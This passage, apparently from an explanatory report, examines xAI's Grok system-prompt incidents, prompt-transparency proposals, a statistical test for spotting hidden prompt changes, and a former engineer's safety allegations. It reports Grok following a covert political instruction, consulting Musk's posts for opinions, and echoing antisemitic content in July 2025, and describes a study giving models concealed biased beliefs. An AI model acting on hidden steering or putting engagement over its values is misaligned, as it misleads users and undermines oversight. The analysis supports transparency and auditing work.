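Some of what a chatbot outputs about its instructions can be reliable. A model can often copy out its system prompt accurately because the prompt is part of its input. Users found the February instruction this way, and Babuschkin confirmed it.

Even if Grok can copy text from its prompt, it may not be able to explain how that text got there. The prompt may not record who wrote a line, when it was added or why, and the model can't see xAI's logs unless someone gives it access. When Grok attributed the instruction to its "creators at xAI" or dated it to Wednesday, it may have been producing a likely answer to a leading question, and it also told CNBC the opposite.

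Grok's ability to read posts on X made its answers even harder to verify. Landymore notes that in one conversation it cited users' posts and media reports as evidence of tampering. If a second user got the same wording from Grok after Tufekci's screenshot became public, that would not have been independent confirmation, because Grok might have found the wording online.

xAI later acknowledged a failure of this kind. In July 2025 it reported that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, reproduced the line that xAI added to the prompt in response: on questions about Grok's identity or behaviour, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted".

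Even an accurate copy of a system prompt can be attributed to the wrong model. In a post three days earlier, Willison (2025) had discussed a screenshot that seemed to show the system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4. He then realised that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a search, and he could not tell which prompt the screenshot showed.

The February text was much better evidence than Tufekci's because it appeared in Grok's displayed reasoning as well as its answers, and because xAI confirmed it. For May, identical copies from separate conversations would have been nearly as strong if they had been collected with search switched off and before any version appeared online. No such copies seem to exist, and nobody outside xAI can collect them now because the company has restored the earlier prompt.

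## Responsibility for Grok's behaviour and the value of published prompts

If xAI had named the person who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025, most of the jokes would have lost their point, but the company would still have had to explain why one person could make the change. xAI decided who could edit the live prompt, what checks a change had to pass, and how much to tell the public afterwards.

This argument has a limit, because no company can stop every determined insider. A firm that strictly enforced its code review and was still outwitted by one would deserve some sympathy. xAI may have been such a firm, but nobody could tell from its statement, and the February incident is evidence that it wasn't.

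### Hidden steering and silent changes

DiResta objects to steering that users can't see. She doesn't ask for a neutral chatbot, because she thinks chatbots always reflect somebody's values. She compares Grok with Google's Gemini, which changed images even for people who had explicitly asked for white Founding Fathers or a male pope, so something between the request and the result was overriding the user. She argues that Grok likewise imposed a political stance on people who had asked about something else.

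She proposed three remedies:

- Companies should publish their system prompts and keep a record of each version.
- They should disclose when they have manually adjusted a model because of the news, a regulator's inquiry or an executive's decision.
- They should keep audit trails for outputs.

The first would have exposed the May instruction only if publication were automatic, since someone who bypasses review is unlikely to post the edit on GitHub. The second relies on the company's honesty, but it would at least have made xAI say whether an executive was involved. DiResta doesn't spell out the third. If it means a record of the prompt and other inputs behind each answer, it would have been the most useful in May, because xAI could have shown the exact instruction and whether it was in the system prompt or, as Colin Fraser suspected, in the Post Analysis.

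Casey Newton, who wrote Platformer's column on the affair (and discloses in it that his boyfriend works at Anthropic), was more worried about changes that nobody announces. His examples from other companies include an unannounced update that made ChatGPT absurdly flattering in April 2025. Google also replaced a Gemini model with a version that was better at programming but, according to some early testers, worse at other things. Newton accepts that some of this tinkering is benign, but he complains that an AI product can work against its users by "changing constantly, without your awareness and permission". He expects owners' politics and advertisers' money to drive more of the changes.

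Some evidence suggests that users want to be told. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts, sorted their contents into seven topics, and then surveyed 109 people using real examples. Of those surveyed, 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts, though about a quarter of that group said it depended on the situation. About 55% of those who answered a question about timing wanted information when the system was updated, the moment that worried Newton. While 79% wanted some influence over the prompt, only 8% wanted to edit it freely, and more people preferred to set preferences or choose from ready-made options.

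Respondents favoured transparency even though 73% accepted that publishing prompts carries security risks. But the sample was small and fairly knowledgeable, and 44% used AI at least daily. People can also easily say in a survey that they want transparency, while far fewer would probably read a prompt of several pages. Only 27% of the choices about what to disclose were for the full text.

The journalist Max Read, whom Platformer quotes, saw an advantage in Musk's apparent meddling. He argued that people may defer to an AI that seems to work like magic, but that one its owner visibly controls deserves "the same suspicion" as a newspaper or cable channel. His argument seems right about Grok's replies in May, which were too strange to be credible. But it depends on people noticing the interference, and a better-written instruction might have left Grok still seeming impartial. Newton expected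 later interventions to be "more subtle, relevant, and personalized".

### Detecting a change from the answers alone

Outsiders don't necessarily need the prompt to notice that somebody has changed it. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that compares a chatbot's answers at two different times. It works as follows:

1. Put a fixed set of questions on a sensitive topic to the chatbot, several times each. Repeat this later.
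2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the embeddings from each date.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and lower if they diverge.
4. Pool the answers to each question, deal them at random into two new groups, and recalculate the similarity. Do this many times.
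5. Count how often a random split gives a similarity as low as the real one, or lower. If this happens less than 5% of the time, report a change.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, replacing some neutral system prompts with biased ones and leaving others unchanged as a control. In one experiment, the biased prompts gave the model a religious outlook. In another, they assigned it a belief in a conspiracy theory but told it not to mention the belief, and the questions covered only general politics. The test was right in 95% to 100% of comparisons. It was also right in all 50 comparisons using Grok 4's published prompt, though these used only one biased version, with a conservative Christian slant.

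The test is too sensitive. Even a typing error in the prompt can produce a detectable shift, so a positive result doesn't show that anyone has changed the chatbot's politics. Anyone who checked one topic every day at the 5% threshold should also expect about 18 false alarms a year. Grok's reply bot would be especially hard to test, because it reads live posts and its answers may change with the news. The method also needs answers from before the change. Kröger and Barkett could not try it on the May instruction because xAI never published the text.

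### The credit xAI received, and what prompts leave out

xAI's decision to publish its prompts went further than most of its competitors had gone. techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of a report from The Verge, describes xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies with public system prompts. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a non-profit group's comparison of AI companies, found no such transparency at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Newton called xAI's decision "a welcome step forward, if the company sticks with it". DiResta thought it might be a good thing, or might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk.

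The published prompts were useful almost immediately. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suspected a side effect of the previous day's instruction, which reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives, but the strange replies about South Africa had already stopped by then. The prompts xAI published that week also told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority, so its ordinary instructions may have contributed. Without the published prompts, nobody could have raised that possibility with any confidence.

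However, a prompt is only one way to control a chatbot. Grok's answers about Musk, Trump and misinformation stayed softer after xAI removed the February instruction, and The Decoder reports that Grok also became more cautious about climate change and Trump's approach to democracy. The cause may have been innocent, but a reader who saw only the prompt would have expected the old answers to return. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked for more openness about xAI's other controls.

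Grok 4, which xAI released that July, provided a clearer example. When users asked for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduces, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. By that account, nobody had instructed Grok to consult Musk. xAI then added an instruction to the prompt to rely on "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Although the public could read this fix on GitHub, nobody could have predicted the problem from the earlier prompt.

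### The July 2025 test

On 8 July 2025, less than two months after xAI made its promises, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI took Grok offline for a time and apologised. The company blamed an outdated instruction that had slipped into the system prompt, and not the underlying model.

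This explanation was much better than the one in May. xAI said it had run ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and it quoted the three lines it held responsible, which Willison (2025) reprints. In them, xAI told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should understand the tone of a post and "reflect that in your response", and that it should reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and go along with hate speech already in the thread.

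Willison pointed out that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Two days after the incident, his best guess at the cause had been two published instructions, which told Grok to assume that the media were biased and not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI may have begun with a similar suspicion, because Neumann and colleagues show that it deleted the second instruction on 9 July, but it eventually blamed different text. If xAI's account is right, anybody who relied on the repository would have suspected the wrong lines.

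The probable reason is that xAI was updating the repository by hand, so the public saw only what somebody had copied there. Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it went live. That would also help with an incident like the one in May, provided the system copied the text Grok was receiving rather than the last version reviewers had approved.

Willison quotes a comment by the software developer Ian Bicking, who thought it "very credulous" to blame the prompt at all. Bicking argued that a small change of prompt could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism, so even if the prompt triggered Grok's behaviour, xAI must have been less careful about the model's safety. He probably overstates how robust the other models were, but his conclusion about responsibility is fair. xAI trains the model as well as writing the prompt, and it could have made Grok refuse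 such instructions. Grok resisted much less in July than in May, when it often hedged or contradicted the claim that somebody apparently wanted it to accept.

A report that xAI was hiding a prompt appeared that same week. An anonymous user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt, and Grok replied that it could not show it. When the user asked whether the prompt told it not to, Grok said yes. This seemed to contradict Babuschkin's statement in February that "we do not protect our system prompts for a reason". But Willison, who passed on the report, soon added that the cause might be a display bug. The prompt apparently contained formatting tags that the interface failed to show, and another user got text out by asking Grok to replace them. The first user's second question was also leading, so the report is poor evidence that xAI was deliberately concealing anything.

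### What became of the promises

xAI kept the repository going after July. By November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, it held prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the reply bot and the "Grok Explain" feature on X, as well as text that xAI inserts when other companies' software uses its models. That is a respectable range, and it includes the product that went wrong in May.

It is less clear that xAI kept the repository up to date. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, listed the last change as six months earlier, although its own summary called the repository "actively updated". In July 2025 xAI had edited the reply bot's published prompt on three days in one week. It seems more likely that the public copies had fallen behind than that xAI left every prompt unchanged through the next winter and spring. xAI may have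 updated the copies since then, but a user can't tell from the repository alone whether its prompts match the ones Grok receives today.

The promises of stricter review and a round-the-clock monitoring team are harder for outsiders to check. xAI said that it noticed the July replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. That is consistent with a working monitoring team, but also with an engineer happening to see the replies on X. xAI's July explanation did not accuse anyone of bypassing the review process. If the new checks were in place and working, either somebody approved a prompt containing the harmful lines or nobody noticed them.

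### Devin Kim's allegations

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has since made broader accusations about how the company treated safety. He joined in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in California, alleging retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, summarises the complaint. Kim says that he repeatedly warned that Grok could foment discrimination and help spread weapons of mass destruction, and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his safety measures. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders.

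Kim repeated some of this to the New York City Council on 16 October 2026. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, quotes him as saying that his boss had called AI safety useless because "AI will kill us all anyway". He also said the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. According to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*, he testified that only three of about 200 technical employees worked on safety training while he was there. That figure doesn't show whether xAI hired its monitoring team, because the team's members might not have counted as technical staff.

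These are Kim's allegations. He is seeking damages and now runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit with a strong interest in the subject. The company has said little in reply and did not immediately answer Reuters in June. It attended the hearing only after a subpoena, and its government affairs manager, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his claims. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. It would be surprising if nobody had briefed Castillo Madrid on a lawsuit that Reuters had covered four months earlier, but that is not proof of perjury.

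Neither the Reuters story nor the reports of the hearing mention the May edit. Kim was working at xAI when it happened, and his account, if true, makes it easier to believe that the company's controls were weak. It does not help identify who changed the prompt. His complaint, as Reuters describes it, does not blame Musk either. Kim says that Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing and that Ba ignored those directions.
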